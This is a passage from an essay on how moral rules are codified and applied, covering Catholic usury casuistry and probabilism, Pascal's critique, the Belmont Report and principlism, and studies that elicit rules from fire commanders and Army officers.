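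In the seventeenth century, Cardinal Juan de Lugo listed the conditions under which a lender could charge for profit he lost by making a loan. The loan had to be the cause of the lost profit. The lender could ask for no more than that profit was worth, and he couldn't collect the charge when he handed over the money. If he lent 1,000 florins and immediately took 100 back, he would be lending 900 and charging for 1,000.

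These conditions meant that a confessor could not judge a loan from the contract alone. Two men might lend the same sum to the same borrower at the same rate, and only the one who would otherwise have kept his money in a chest would sin. Alphonsus Liguori, the leading Catholic moral theologian of the eighteenth century, let a lender who hadn't decided whether to invest his money charge something for giving up the choice. In the same way, he reasoned, a man who was unsure whether to go fishing tomorrow could ask for payment for promising not to. Liguori even allowed a full-time moneylender to charge interest if he would otherwise have earned his money in some other honest business.

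The Jesuit Leonard Lessius, who knew the businessmen of Antwerp well, had already accepted several more grounds for charging interest. Vismara lists the trouble of managing a loan, the hope of profit and the fear of loss. Lessius's critics complained that so many exceptions threatened the whole ban.

Merchants could also avoid making a loan by using the triple contract. Suppose an investor puts 1,000 florins into a merchant's business and expects a profit of 100. This is a partnership, which was lawful. In a second contract, the investor gives up 30 of his expected profit in return for a guarantee that he will get his 1,000 back. This is insurance, which was also lawful. In a third, he swaps the remaining 70, which he might not receive, for a guaranteed 50. The merchant now has 1,000 florins and owes 1,050 whatever happens, as if he had borrowed at five per cent.

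Some Jesuit confessors refused to absolve people who lent at five per cent, and their colleague Peter Canisius asked his superiors for a ruling on the triple contract. A committee of Jesuit theologians failed to reach one in 1573. In 1581 a second committee decided that a plain loan at five per cent was not legitimate in itself but that the triple contract was. The merchant owed the same sum either way, so it is hard to see why the difference in paperwork should matter so much. Lessius argued that the triple contract benefited both sides, giving merchants cheap funds and widows and orphans a steady income, but this argument supports the plain loan equally well.

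In the nineteenth century the ban on usury stopped mattering much in practice. *Usury Redux*, a summary of John Noonan's history of the subject, dates the change in what confessors did from 1822. In 1903 the Belgian theologian Jozef-Ernest van Roey argued that in a modern economy anyone with money can find a profitable use for it. A confessor could therefore presume, without asking for proof, that every honest lender had given up some profit. Usury was still a sin, but a priest would now rarely have to condemn what a lender charged.

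### What held the exceptions together

Van Roey said the teaching had not changed and credited "only the progress of economic life itself". That can't be the whole explanation, because Aquinas had refused compensation for lost profit even to a lender with a definite investment in mind. Later theologians changed that rule as well as applying it to new facts. They might reply that they were only working out what Aquinas's own principles required, and as McDowell admitted, the line between doing that and changing a rule is not sharp.

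Advent sides with the later theologians, although he rejects their theory of usury. He acknowledges that other historians regard the exceptions as inconsistent with the ban or as a way round it. The triple contract does look like a way round it. The title for lost profit is easier to defend, because one idea explains both the ban and the exception: a lender may recover what a loan costs him but may not charge for the loan itself. One idea likewise explains both the rule about keeping promises and its exception for threats. A confessor in 1900 who had only a list of Aquinas's verdicts would have misjudged most of the loans he heard of, and he would have done much better if he had known the idea behind those verdicts.

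Historians disagree about whether casuists started from principles or from cases. According to the Catholic Encyclopedia, casuistry only applies principles borrowed from moral theology. Jonsen and Toulmin hold that people first recognise clear cases of cruelty or fairness, and that principles rest on those cases. Gaffney, reviewing their 1988 book *The Abuse of Casuistry*, could not see why they wanted to call such a procedure casuistry.

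The history of lending gives some support to each side. The ban on charging interest is older than Aquinas's argument for it, and Advent notes that many earlier authors had defended it only with circular arguments. So people were confident that charging interest was wrong long before anyone could explain well why. But later writers used Aquinas's argument to decide cases he had never considered.

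### When the experts disagreed

A priest who looked up strict mental reservation around 1610 would have found respected theologians on both sides, and would have needed a rule for choosing between them.

Theologians called an opinion "probable" if competent experts held it or good arguments supported it. They did not mean that it was more likely true than false, so an opinion and its opposite could both be probable. According to Schuessler's *Probabilitas* (2026), the traditional norm let people follow either the better supported opinion or the safer one, meaning the one that carried less risk of sin. In the late 1570s Bartolomé de Medina, a Dominican professor at Salamanca, proposed a more lenient rule, known as probabilism, which let people act on a probable opinion even if the opposite opinion was more probable.

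Suppose ten respected theologians have written about a contract. Seven forbid it and three allow it, and both groups give serious arguments. The strictest school, the tutiorists, would tell a merchant to avoid the contract, because he can't sin by doing so. Probabiliorists would tell him to follow the seven if he found their case stronger. Under Medina's rule, he could follow the three. Liguori later took a middle position, allowing people to follow the more lenient opinion if it was about as well supported as the stricter one. The laxists, the most lenient school, would accept very slight support.

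Medina's rule did not apply when body or soul was at great risk. For example, a doctor could not choose the less well supported of two treatments just because some expert had approved it.

Probabilism has some merit, though it can sound like an excuse for doing whatever one likes. The priest may be wrong about which side has the better arguments, and a merchant who follows three learned and serious people is hardly acting in bad faith. Vismara quotes the Jesuit professor Martino Fornari, who thought that in doubtful matters one should be readier to absolve than to condemn. Schuessler connects the rule with reasonable disagreement. For example, committee members can go along with a view they reject if they accept that a sensible person could hold it.

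Most Catholic theologians soon accepted the new rule. Maryks took a census of Jesuit writings on confession published between 1554 and 1650 and found that tutiorist books dominated for most of the sixteenth century, but probabilism had taken over by the seventeenth.

Probabilism is unusual among codified rules because it is about opinions rather than acts such as lending or lying. It let a priest with little training give a defensible answer without working out who was right, though he still had to decide which authors were good enough to count. Each respected author who approved of an act added it to the list of permitted ones, and a later author who disapproved could not easily remove it. The list would therefore tend to grow unless someone with more authority stepped in.

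It also made verdicts harder to predict, because a confessor could choose among the permitted opinions or belong to a stricter school. In Lyon in the 1760s, some people feared that priests of the Oratory would replace the more lenient Jesuits. They said that one word from an Oratorian could take a hundred thousand crowns out of trade and ruin more than fifty families.

### Pascal's attack

The mathematician Blaise Pascal made casuistry notorious with letters he published anonymously in 1656 and 1657, during a dispute between the Jesuits and the Jansenists, a strict Catholic movement that he supported. In *The Provincial Letters of Blaise Pascal*, the narrator visits a friendly Jesuit who proudly reads out his order's most lenient rulings. One excuses a man from fasting if he can't sleep without supper. The man could keep the fast by having his snack in the morning and his one full meal in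 the evening, but he needn't, because nobody is obliged to change the order of his meals.

Pascal's eighth letter discusses the Mohatra contract, in which a man who needs cash buys cloth on credit at a high price and immediately sells it back to the same merchant for less, in cash. He has in effect borrowed at interest, though on paper there are only two sales. Pascal also attacked the practice of "directing the intention", under which a man could kill to protect his honour without sin if he thought about his honour and not about revenge.

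Pascal wrote that the Jesuits had many lax casuists and a few severe ones. He thought this was deliberate, since it let the order offer penitents whatever kind of advice they wanted.

The popes agreed with part of this criticism. In 1679 Innocent XI condemned 65 lax propositions. One was that a lender may charge extra because money today is worth more than money later, and two were defenses of strict mental reservation. Another was that a person always acts prudently in relying on a probable opinion, however slight its probability. But Innocent did not condemn Medina's rule. In 1690 Alexander VIII condemned the opposite extreme, the claim that people may not follow even the most probable of probable opinions. The popes ruled out some opinions and left priests to choose among the rest. This resembles Wallace's suggestion that principles may do no more than limit what people do.

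Defenders of the casuists say that Pascal picked unrepresentative cases. The Catholic Encyclopedia says that critics took the laxists as typical and ignored "the vast body of conservative theologians". A Catholic reference work is hardly neutral, but Vismara's research partly supports it. She found that Jesuits were rarely among the most important laxists and that strict Jesuits were not unusual. When Benedict XIV set up a committee on usury in the 1740s, its two Jesuit members agreed on its definition but took opposite approaches to actual cases. Some Jesuits who were lenient in their books were severe in their sermons.

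This is a good defence of the Jesuits but a weaker defence of probabilism. If people may follow any respected author, one rash author can do a lot of harm, however sensible the others are. Pascal needed to show only that a penitent could rely on the ruling about supper, not that it was typical.

### A code and a record of rulings

Jewish law has long had both a code and a growing collection of rulings. Joseph Karo's *Shulchan Aruch*, first printed in 1565, states the law in short numbered paragraphs, and Moses Isserles soon added notes where the customs of central and eastern European Jews differed. Rabbis have also written responsa, which are reasoned answers to questions from individuals, communities or other rabbis. Later rabbis cite them, dispute them and apply them to new cases.

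The Torah forbids Jews to charge one another interest, so rabbis developed an agreement called the *heter iska*. It treats the lender as an investor in the borrower's business, much as the triple contract does.

Rabbis still needed responsa after the code was written, and some distrusted codes altogether. Judah Loew of Prague, a younger contemporary of Karo, preferred a judge who reasoned from the Talmud and sometimes made mistakes to one who took correct answers from a code without understanding them. Responsa give the question, the ruling and the argument together, so a reader can check both the rabbi's reasoning and whether he followed the code.

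### Priests as sources of principles today

Nobody can do the same for confession, because priests may never reveal what they hear. The manuals show what theologians told confessors to do, but not how often confessors did it. Researchers can't easily get round this by recording confessions, because the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith (1973) announced that anyone who tape-records one, "whether true or simulated", is automatically excommunicated.

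In January 2007 the Italian magazine *L'Espresso* reported on visits to 24 churches in five cities, where a reporter confessed to invented sins or asked about invented dilemmas. Allen writes in *Big scoop in Italy* that all 24 priests condemned abortion but that the reporter got conflicting advice about divorce, stem-cell research and prostitution. Some answers departed from official teaching. When the reporter told a priest in Naples that a family had let a doctor disconnect a paralysed father's respirator, the priest said he would have done the same, according to The Irish Times' *Article on priests' dilemmas angers Vatican*. The Mail & Guardian's *Priests leave doctrines outside confessional* (2007) reports that another priest encouraged the reporter, who was posing as a researcher, to accept a well-paid job working on embryonic stem cells.

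Allen thinks such differences are how the system is supposed to work. The Vatican states general norms, and the priest adapts them to the person in front of him, so that "confessors cannot be replaced by a computer program". This would explain why priests say different things to different people, but not why they would give conflicting advice about the same story. If the reporter told several priests the same story, some of the variation came from the priests.

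The magazine's test is weak evidence. The published accounts omit how many priests heard each story and how many gave each answer, and journalists tend to print the most surprising quotations. Catholic News Agency reported that when a Chilean newspaper copied the idea, a bishop complained that it had taken the priests' answers out of context.

Formal studies of how clergy reason about morality are scarce, and none of the evidence here measures how well confessors judge. Robinson, in *A Study of Stages of Moral Development Among the Full Time Leadership*, tested 67 full-time clergy in the Church of the Brethren, a Protestant denomination whose ministers do not do a Catholic confessor's job. He used the Defining Issues Test, in which people read moral dilemmas and rank the considerations that matter most. Its "P score" measures how much weight they give to general principles rather than to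 personal interest or existing rules and laws. The clergy averaged 52.3. Robinson placed 95.5% at the "conventional" stages of moral development, where people reason mainly from social rules and expectations, and none at the stages above. He believed most institutions would produce similar results.

People taking the test only rank considerations they are given, so a high score would not show that a minister could supply good principles. The test also favours people who reason from general principles. A confessor who judged each dilemma well by comparing it with an older case might get a low score.

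## The Belmont Report and agreement on cases without agreed principles

In the 1970s Albert Jonsen was a member of a US national commission on the ethics of experiments on people, and Stephen Toulmin was on its staff. In 2004 Toulmin told HHS, the US health department, that this experience led them to write their book on casuistry.

Congress created the commission in July 1974. A few years earlier, newspapers had exposed the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left poor black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe the disease. Congress wanted recommendations on research with fetuses, children, prisoners and people in mental institutions. It also told the commissioners to identify the basic ethical principles that should govern all research on human subjects.

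HHS's *Read the Belmont Report* reproduces the commission's statement of principles and lists its eleven members. The chairman, Kenneth Ryan, was a doctor at a Boston women's hospital. Dorothy Height was president of the National Council of Negro Women, and Jonsen was then a Catholic priest who taught ethics at a medical school. Five members were scientists, and the other six included lawyers and theologians. Toulmin (1982), in *Equity and Principles*, recalls that one observer expected to see "matters of eternal principle decided by a six to five vote".

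The commissioners began with research on fetuses, because the law gave them only a few months to report on it. They met every month for nearly four years, and in February 1976 they spent four days discussing principles at Belmont House, a country mansion in Maryland. The drafts of their statement of principles got shorter over the next two years. Jonsen told HHS that he and four colleagues made the final cuts at his home, going through the earlier versions together while he typed. He thought the result was too abstract to attract much attention. The department published it in April 1979 as the Belmont Report, and it became one of the most influential documents in research ethics.

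### Three principles

Researchers already had codes, such as the Nuremberg Code, which dates from the trials of Nazi doctors. The commissioners thought the rules in these codes sometimes conflicted and were often hard to apply to complex situations. They hoped a few broader principles would help people write, criticise and interpret such rules. The last column of the table gives Jonsen's view of how the Tuskegee study violated each principle.

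| Principle | What it requires | Main application | What went wrong at Tuskegee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Let people make their own decisions, and protect those who can't | Informed consent | The men did not consent |
| Beneficence | Do no harm, and make the possible benefits as large and the possible harms as small as you can | Weighing risks against benefits | The men got no benefit |
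| Justice | Share the benefits and burdens of research fairly | Choosing subjects | The researchers exploited a deprived minority |

The Belmont Report's applications are more specific than its principles. For consent to be valid, people must have enough information, understand it and agree freely. The report suggests telling subjects whatever a "reasonable volunteer" would need to know. This may be more than a patient would need to know, because a volunteer doesn't need the procedure. On justice, the report says that researchers should generally recruit adults before children, and should not choose prisoners or welfare patients just because they are easy to recruit.

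Sometimes a single principle supports both sides of a question. Respect for persons seems to require both letting prisoners volunteer for research and protecting them from pressure to volunteer. The commissioners called this a dilemma and did not resolve it in the report. Jonsen says that when they looked into prison research, they found a different kind of pressure from the one they had imagined. Prisoners were rewarding their friends and punishing their enemies, and research had become part of that system. Anyone applying the principle of respect in a prison needed to know this and could not have worked it out from the principle alone.

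### Agreeing on what but not on why

According to Toulmin, the commissioners took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it with easier ones. They almost always came close to agreeing, even on details such as how to obtain consent for medical research on five-year-olds. When they disagreed, they knew exactly what the disagreement was about, and it never set the scientists against the other members.

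The commission's members began to disagree when they explained their conclusions. Catholics appealed to Catholic principles and humanists to humanist ones. All of them were surer of their conclusions than of the principles that were supposed to support them. Toulmin came to suspect that these principles added nothing to the case for a recommendation and only connected the recommendation to each member's other beliefs. He and Jonsen concluded that moral knowledge lies first in particular cases.

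The members' agreement alone doesn't show that they reached their verdicts without applying principles. A Catholic and a humanist might each apply their own principles and reach the same verdict. Better evidence is that the members were surer of their verdicts than of their principles. If someone's only reason for a verdict is that it follows from a principle, they should not be surer of the verdict than of the principle. But the members may still have been following rules they couldn't state, as native speakers do with grammar.

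Toulmin's account also makes the members sound more divided than they were. They couldn't agree on their deepest reasons, but they agreed to publish three principles. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, say the commission based its recommendations on these principles. That can't be quite right, because the commissioners had to make their recommendations on fetuses well before they went to Belmont House. They may have relied on the principles before writing them down, but we can't tell from Toulmin's recollections whether they did.

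In *The Birth of the Belmont Report*, his 1998 testimony to a later commission, Jonsen says instead that the members believed in principles but "worked as casuists". They regarded all three principles as prima facie, in Ross's sense, and did not rank them. Jonsen still thinks that respect for persons comes first in practice, because the members wanted to reject the idea that benefits to society could justify using people against their will. He later compared the principles to the Bill of Rights, which also does not rank rights and leaves courts to resolve conflicts between them. Toulmin, however, told HHS that the members had not thought enough about how to balance the principles.

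Jonsen thinks that allowing exceptions is respectable but dangerous. Nobody can list the exceptional circumstances in advance, and unscrupulous people will look for exceptions that suit them. He doubts that a document can prevent this, because prevention requires people who "criticize each other's readiness to make exception". The commissioners had therefore recommended a permanent Ethical Advisory Board to interpret the principles and consider the hardest questions. As of 1998, federal regulations required the board, but the requirement was ignored and no board existed.

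That left interpretation to the local boards that approve individual studies. When Jonsen spoke to a group of board members in Portland, many of them had never heard of the Belmont Report. They worked from the federal regulations, which are much more specific.

### Research that cannot help the child

The commissioners struggled most with research that exposes children to more than minimal risk without benefiting them. They addressed it in Recommendation Six of the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects' *Research Involving Children* (1977). Suppose that during a polio epidemic, researchers want to take spinal fluid from healthy seven-year-olds. The procedure is painful and somewhat risky and won't benefit these children, but it might help stop the epidemic.

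The commissioners sorted research on children by risk. Local boards could approve studies with minimal risk, roughly that of everyday life or a routine check-up. HHS allows such studies if the researchers ask for the children's assent and their parents' permission. Even "minimal risk" needs interpretation. The National Academies note that the commissioners' definition mentioned only harm, while the later regulations also mention discomfort.

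If the risk is slightly more than minimal and the child won't benefit, a local board can approve the study only if it is likely to produce vital knowledge about a disorder or condition the child has. The seven-year-olds are healthy, so their study doesn't qualify. Recommendation Six allows research that doesn't qualify under the other rules only if it tackles a serious problem affecting children's health or welfare, and only if a national ethics board and the head of the government department approve it.

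The three principles settle many questions about the spinal fluid study. The researchers must first find out whether they could learn the same thing from animals or adults. They need the parents' permission, and if a girl says no, they should leave her alone. They can't recruit from an orphanage just because it is convenient. They may study children only because polio strikes children in particular.

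The principles don't settle whether the study should go ahead. Beneficence requires the researchers not to harm these children, but also to help the children who will otherwise catch polio. The commissioners admitted in the Belmont Report that this problem remained. They wrote that some people held that such research was never acceptable, and others replied that banning it would rule out research of great benefit to future children.

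The theologians Paul Ramsey and Richard McCormick had already argued about the underlying question. Ramsey thought it wrong to use a child for other people's benefit, because a child can't volunteer. McCormick thought that parents could agree on a child's behalf to low-risk research, because helping others at little risk is something the child ought to choose. McCormick's argument is plausible for a blood sample but weakens as the risk grows, and the risk of the spinal fluid study is somewhere in the middle.

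Jonsen told HHS that the commission almost came to "a dead-end" on such research. He said it had to wait for a real emergency and then ask how urgent the situation was and how likely the various harms and benefits were. He suggested that justice might then prevail over the rights of individual children. In his 1998 testimony, however, he had said that the exceptions rested clearly on respect for persons, so even one member's account of why the recommendation was right changed over six years.

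Comparing cases did no better here than applying principles. The commissioners agreed on who should decide and what they should consider, but not on what the decision should be, so an official could follow Recommendation Six exactly and still not know whether to approve the study.

### Balancing and specification

Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, two philosophers who had helped the commission, extended its approach from research to all of medicine. Their textbook, *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, became the standard statement of principlism, which works from a few mid-level principles with no fixed ranking. Their four principles are respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence and justice, and each can be outweighed, as Ross's duties can. In *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, Beauchamp says that the principles come from the morality that all reasonable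 people share and from the traditions of medicine, not from a philosophical system.

Principlists handle conflicts between principles in two ways. Balancing means deciding which principle matters more in the case at hand. Specification means adding detail to a principle until it no longer conflicts with the others. Henry Richardson, who developed specification, says the added clauses should state such things as what, where, when, why, how and by whom. The casuists had used almost the same list of questions to bring out the facts of a case.

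Suppose two Jehovah's Witnesses refuse a blood transfusion for their son on religious grounds. A doctor who decides by balancing would weigh the parents' authority against the harm to the boy. She would probably overrule them if the transfusion was safe and he would die without it, but she might not if the treatment was painful and unlikely to work.

*Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* quotes Beauchamp's specified rule for this case, that doctors must respect parents' refusal of treatment unless it amounts to abuse or neglect, or violates one of the child's rights. Refusing a child blood that he needs to survive counts as neglect, so the doctor may give the transfusion without weighing one principle against another.

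Specification can also happen in stages. Beauchamp gives the example of doctors who do research on their own patients and may be tempted to put the research first. A hospital could forbid them to combine the two roles. If this turned out to be bad for everyone, it could let them combine the roles as long as they told patients about the conflict of interest.

*Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* (2006) objects that specification hides the moral reasoning. The doctor who looks up the transfusion rule sees the result of earlier weighing but not the reasons for it. She also has to decide what counts as neglect. That is easy if the boy will certainly die, but harder if the parents refuse a gruelling treatment with a one-in-five chance of success. She will then have to compare the same harms and benefits she would have balanced without the rule.

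Arras makes a similar objection in *Principles and Particularity*, a 1994 article about the role of cases in medical ethics. Richardson's supporters complain that balancing depends on unsupported intuition. But anyone who specifies a principle has to choose which exceptions to include, and can do so only by deciding which considerations matter more. Arras thinks that unless a higher principle ranks those considerations, specifying is no more objective than balancing.

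This is right about where the rule comes from, but a specified rule still has practical advantages. Parents can read it before their child falls ill and get some idea of what the hospital will do, much as Hooker's farmer knew roughly what would lead Gerry to break his promise. They can't learn much from a doctor's promise to weigh everything carefully. The rule also makes two doctors more likely to treat the same refusal in the same way.

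### Furlan on the endless rulebook

Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, argues that nobody could finish specifying the principles. He accepts that a detailed principle can allow for holism by mentioning the circumstances that change a reason's force. But there may be infinitely many combinations of non-moral facts, and any of them might contain something that cancels or reverses a reason, so he concludes that no finite set of principles could cover them all.

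The number of combinations doesn't show this by itself, since even "add 2" covers infinitely many cases. Furlan also needs to show that the exceptions follow no pattern that a finite rule could describe. He says there are good grounds to think that reasons change their force in a very large and probably infinite number of circumstances, but they could still do so in a regular way.

Furlan's second argument is that a complete rulebook would be useless even if someone could write it. He compares it to the US tax code, which he puts at 70,000 pages. Doctors couldn't learn so many rules, and whenever two conflicted, somebody would have to write another. But simple principles are too vague to act on. He would rather train people's judgment than add more rules.

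Toulmin supports his view with the story of a disabled woman who could not live on her benefits, so she ran a telephone answering service from her bed. When the local benefits office found out, it cut her payments and told her to return some of the money. She killed herself. The television reporter who covered the story said there should be a rule to prevent this kind of thing. Toulmin noticed that the reporter had asked for another rule rather than for officials to have the freedom to bend the existing ones.

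Principlists can reply that they never meant to finish specifying their rules. Beauchamp expects people to keep revising specified rules as new circumstances arise, and he and Childress accept that some dilemmas may have no solution. Furlan answers that once people start closing the gap between principles and decisions, it is hard to say where they should stop. But a hospital can stop when its rules deal well enough with the cases it usually gets. The transfusion rule, for example, is useful even though nobody has listed every form of neglect.

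Furlan's conclusion therefore counts most strongly against rules meant to be applied mechanically. He accepts that moral facts form loose patterns, just as nearly all crows are black. A doctor who knows those patterns can use them as a guide, though she has to watch for exceptions.

### Can cases stand on their own?

Arras thinks casuists accurately describe how people in hospitals reason. Doctors and ethicists compare a new case with a famous one and ask whether the differences matter. He also agrees that people are more certain about clear cases than about theories. For example, Nazi doctors killed prisoners by exposing them to extreme cold. If a moral theory implied that this was acceptable, it would be better to give up the theory.

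He imagines a nursing home whose medical director wants to find out why patients with Alzheimer's disease refuse to eat. Like the Nazis' victims, the patients would be studied without their informed consent, which they are unable to give. But the director wants to film people at meals, whereas the Nazi experimenters froze their victims. The patients' families and an ethics committee have also agreed to the study. A casuist could reasonably conclude that it is far enough from the Nazi experiments to be acceptable.

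To reach that conclusion, the casuist needs some idea of which differences matter. The two studies also took place in different countries and decades, and nobody thinks this makes the second one acceptable. Arras argues that casuists must rely on general norms of relevance, whether or not they state them. He doubts that anyone can see the moral point of a case by "immaculate perception". A casuist could answer, with McDowell, that people learn to notice what matters without learning a norm. This may be true of an experienced judge, but it doesn't help settle a disagreement between judges who notice different things.

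Carson Strong, a casuist, discusses a baby with a severe genetic disorder whose gullet does not reach her stomach. She has a 10% chance of surviving her first year, and if she does, she will have severe mental disabilities. Her parents want no surgery and no artificial feeding. Strong compares her with two babies who have the same gullet problem. One would grow up with fairly mild disabilities, so doctors should operate even if the parents object. The other was born without most of his brain, so doctors may follow the parents' wishes. Strong thinks the girl's case is more like the second baby's.

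*Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* contains a convincing reply to Strong, who compares a baby who may need an operation with two other babies. Strong decides which of the two she resembles by considering how long she is likely to live and how aware she will be. Those are also the reasons for and against operating, so the comparison adds little to the argument.

Arras thinks that people develop principles from their judgments about cases, use those principles to judge new cases, and can revise either in light of the other. Philosophers call this process reflective equilibrium, and Arras prefers it to going back to deducing verdicts from principles. Beauchamp and Childress accept it too, and moderate casuists admit that they need some principles, so Arras sees little left for the two sides to disagree about.

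Critics also charge that casuistry depends on a consensus it can't justify. Casuists start from settled cases, but a case may be settled only because everyone shares the same prejudice. Beauchamp says casuists have too few resources to guard against bad social conventions. There may also be too few settled cases. In 1976 the judges of the California Supreme Court split over whether a therapist should break confidentiality to protect someone a patient has threatened. Their decision was legally binding, but a split vote doesn't settle the question for ethicists.

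Casuists can reply that principles depend on consensus just as much. Beauchamp himself says that the norms of common morality rest on social conventions and historical traditions. And people test proposed principles against cases they feel sure about, such as the Nazi experiments. Jonsen proposes to guard against bias by having people argue about exceptions face to face, but that helps only if at least one of them doesn't share the bias.

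The history of lying to patients shows how a consensus can mislead people who reason from principles as well as those who reason from cases. In 1803 the English physician Thomas Percival wrote that if the truth might kill a patient, telling him would be "a gross and unfeeling wrong". Many doctors agreed with him for a long time, and a casuist of that period could have treated the case as settled. American medical ethicists now generally think that the patient has a right to know, though Arras says they reached this view only after a long struggle. Percival also defended the lie with principles, arguing that doctors should above all avoid harming their patients and do them good.

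## Army officers and special forces as sources of moral rules

Soldiers and firefighters may have to choose in seconds, whereas Percival had time to set out his reasons for lying to a dying patient. Afterwards, they may remember only that the choice seemed obvious, so psychologists who want to learn from them have had to find better questions than "What rules do you follow?"

The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed one of the best-known interviews of this kind with fire commanders, in a project for the US Army Research Institute, according to *Critical Decision Method* on Gary Klein's website. Its main feature is that the interviewer asks about one real event, not about the job in general. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, describe roughly these steps:

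1. Choose an incident. The interviewer asks for a recent one, usually from the past three months, in which a less experienced person might have failed. Mistakes are useful too.
2. Hear the story. The expert tells it from beginning to end, and the interviewer interrupts as little as possible.
3. Build a timeline. They put the events in order, often with the help of a map, and note what the expert knew at each moment.
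4. Find the turning points. These are the moments when the expert's view of the situation changed, or when someone else might have acted differently.
5. Probe each one. What did you see or hear? What were you trying to achieve? Did it remind you of anything? What would have happened if you had done nothing?

The interviewer therefore goes over the same event several times, which Gary Klein's website calls "sweeps". Klein's team adapted an older method, the critical incident technique. *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide from the US health research agency AHRQ, recommends that the timeline include the person's thoughts as well as physical events such as an alarm going off.

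One fire commander ordered a crowd to move back because he remembered an earlier fire in which flames burned through a billboard's supports and it crashed into the street. If someone had asked him for his rule, he might have said "Keep the public at a safe distance", which any recruit knows. But an interviewer who hears about the billboard learns what he was looking at and why it worried him.

Klein and MacGregor think experts under time pressure rarely compare options. They recognise a situation as typical, think of the usual response, and check it if there is time. If they see it won't work, they adjust it or try the next most typical one. An interviewer who asked how experts weighed their options might hear about a comparison that never took place, much as some people in the trolley experiments made up explanations for their verdicts. Klein's questions reduce this risk but don't remove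 it, because experts still reconstruct the event from memory and the analysts infer a good deal from what they say.

### Turning officers' stories into rules

In the early 1990s, psychologists at Yale, including Robert Sternberg, worked with officers who taught at the West Point military academy to find out what Army leaders learn from experience. In *Tacit Knowledge in Military Leadership*, Horvath, Forsythe and colleagues (1994) interviewed 81 US Army officers who led platoons, companies (made up of several platoons) or battalions (made up of several companies). The interviewers said they didn't want doctrine or the "party line", and asked each officer for a story about an experience that had taught them something about leadership. Some officers were sure that an event had taught them a lesson but couldn't say what it was, even after further questions.

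Two researchers rewrote the lessons as statements of the form "if, then, because". Three senior officers, with 72 years of military leadership between them, then changed, removed or added statements until they agreed on a final list of 174. Battalion commanders supplied an average of 3.7 statements each and platoon leaders 1.4.

One battalion commander had noticed that his company commanders took on jobs that were too big for their units because they didn't want to ask for help. One of them worked his soldiers overtime for two weeks on a job that would have taken two days with the battalion's resources. The researchers turned his story into this statement, slightly shortened here:

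- **If** your company commanders badly want top ratings, take on missions that exceed their means, and are reluctant to ask for help,
- **then** make them assess their resources before they accept a mission,
- **because** this may stop them from overburdening their units.

The last clause makes the statement more useful than a bare instruction, because an officer who knows what the assessment is for can tell when it has become pointless paperwork.

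About three-quarters of the statements made existing Army doctrine more concrete, and the rest filled gaps in it or limited it. For example, under that doctrine, officers should pass on orders from above as if they were their own. Five of the company commanders' statements are about when not to. In one, a commander who disagrees with a directive may tell his subordinate leaders what he really thinks if several conditions are met. One is that the directive is "not unethical", which nobody defined. Someone with no moral judgment couldn't apply this statement, and it doesn't cover what a commander should do when a directive *is* unethical.

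### Moral advice and practical advice

Horvath and colleagues studied leadership and didn't separate moral statements from practical ones. Many are plainly practical. For example, an officer whose boss takes out his anger on anyone who brings bad news should keep him well informed, so that little comes as a surprise. An officer who wants the battalion's second-in-command to help him influence the commander should first help with the second-in-command's own work. The statement about resources is mainly practical too, although following it would spare some soldiers two weeks of overtime.

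Others deal with moral conflicts:

| Situation | Advice | What is in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Your commander has unjustly destroyed several officers' careers, morale is dangerously low, and talking to him has failed | Go over his head | Loyalty and fairness |
| A soldier will lose money because his superiors failed to do their job | Protect him, even at some risk to yourself | Self-interest and care for subordinates |
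| An order makes no sense, and you could achieve its purpose in a way that is better for your soldiers and harms nobody | Disobey it | Obedience and welfare |
| A soldier is suicidal, and his safety matters more than his privacy | Tell the platoon and ask them to watch over him | Privacy and safety |
| A sensitive item is missing, and you expect to find it before the next scheduled report | Wait until then to tell the battalion, as long as nobody files a false report | Openness and protecting the unit |

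These are recognisably moral rules, but an officer has to decide for himself whether a career was "unjustly" destroyed or whether safety outweighs privacy. To apply the statement about disobeying orders, he also has to know his commander's personality, which bears much more on whether he will get away with disobedience than on whether it is right.

Some of the advice is morally doubtful. One company commander would share information with rival commanders so that nobody failed, but withhold a few training techniques to stay ahead of them. Another statement advises officers who respect their boss to protect his credibility by blaming his unreasonable orders on "the system". This may be good for discipline, but it deceives the soldiers. The officers were describing what had worked for them, and "if, then, because" statements can record useful lies as well as duties.

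Officers probably kept worse things to themselves. In about four-fifths of the interviews, the lead interviewer was a uniformed officer of the subject's rank or higher. He promised confidentiality, but few lieutenants would tell a colonel how their platoon covers up a theft. The researchers also included only knowledge that served the Army's legitimate goals. That was sensible for a training project, but it means their list can't show what misconduct officers tolerate.

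### Testing the statements

In *Tacit Knowledge in Military Leadership*, Hedlund, Horvath and colleagues (1998) turned the statements into a test and gave it to 562 officers in 44 battalions. Each question described a situation, such as the boss who hates bad news, and listed several responses. Officers rated each response from 1 ("extremely bad") to 9 ("extremely good"), and scored well if their ratings were close to the average of experts' ratings. The researchers had chosen these experts from officers who did well in the Army's own system of evaluation and promotion.

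Hedlund and colleagues then compared the scores with ratings of each officer's effectiveness as a leader, given by people who worked with them. A correlation of 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Among platoon leaders, the scores correlated at between 0.14 and 0.20 with superiors' ratings, but not significantly with peers' ratings. Among company commanders, they correlated at about 0.2 with peers' ratings of overall and task leadership. The highest correlation was 0.42, with superiors' overall ratings of battalion commanders, but it was based on only 24 officers.

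A correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings, so the test was a weak predictor for most officers. It still did better than months in the job, which did not predict ratings at all. For platoon leaders and company commanders, it also accounted for some variation that a test of verbal ability did not.

The ratings were also unreliable. Superiors' and subordinates' overall ratings of the same battalion commanders correlated at just 0.03, so the two groups barely agreed about who led well. None of the raters judged whether an officer was honest or fair. A good score shows that someone thinks like the officers the Army promotes, and is slight evidence that some colleagues will think well of him.

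### Do experts use rules at all?

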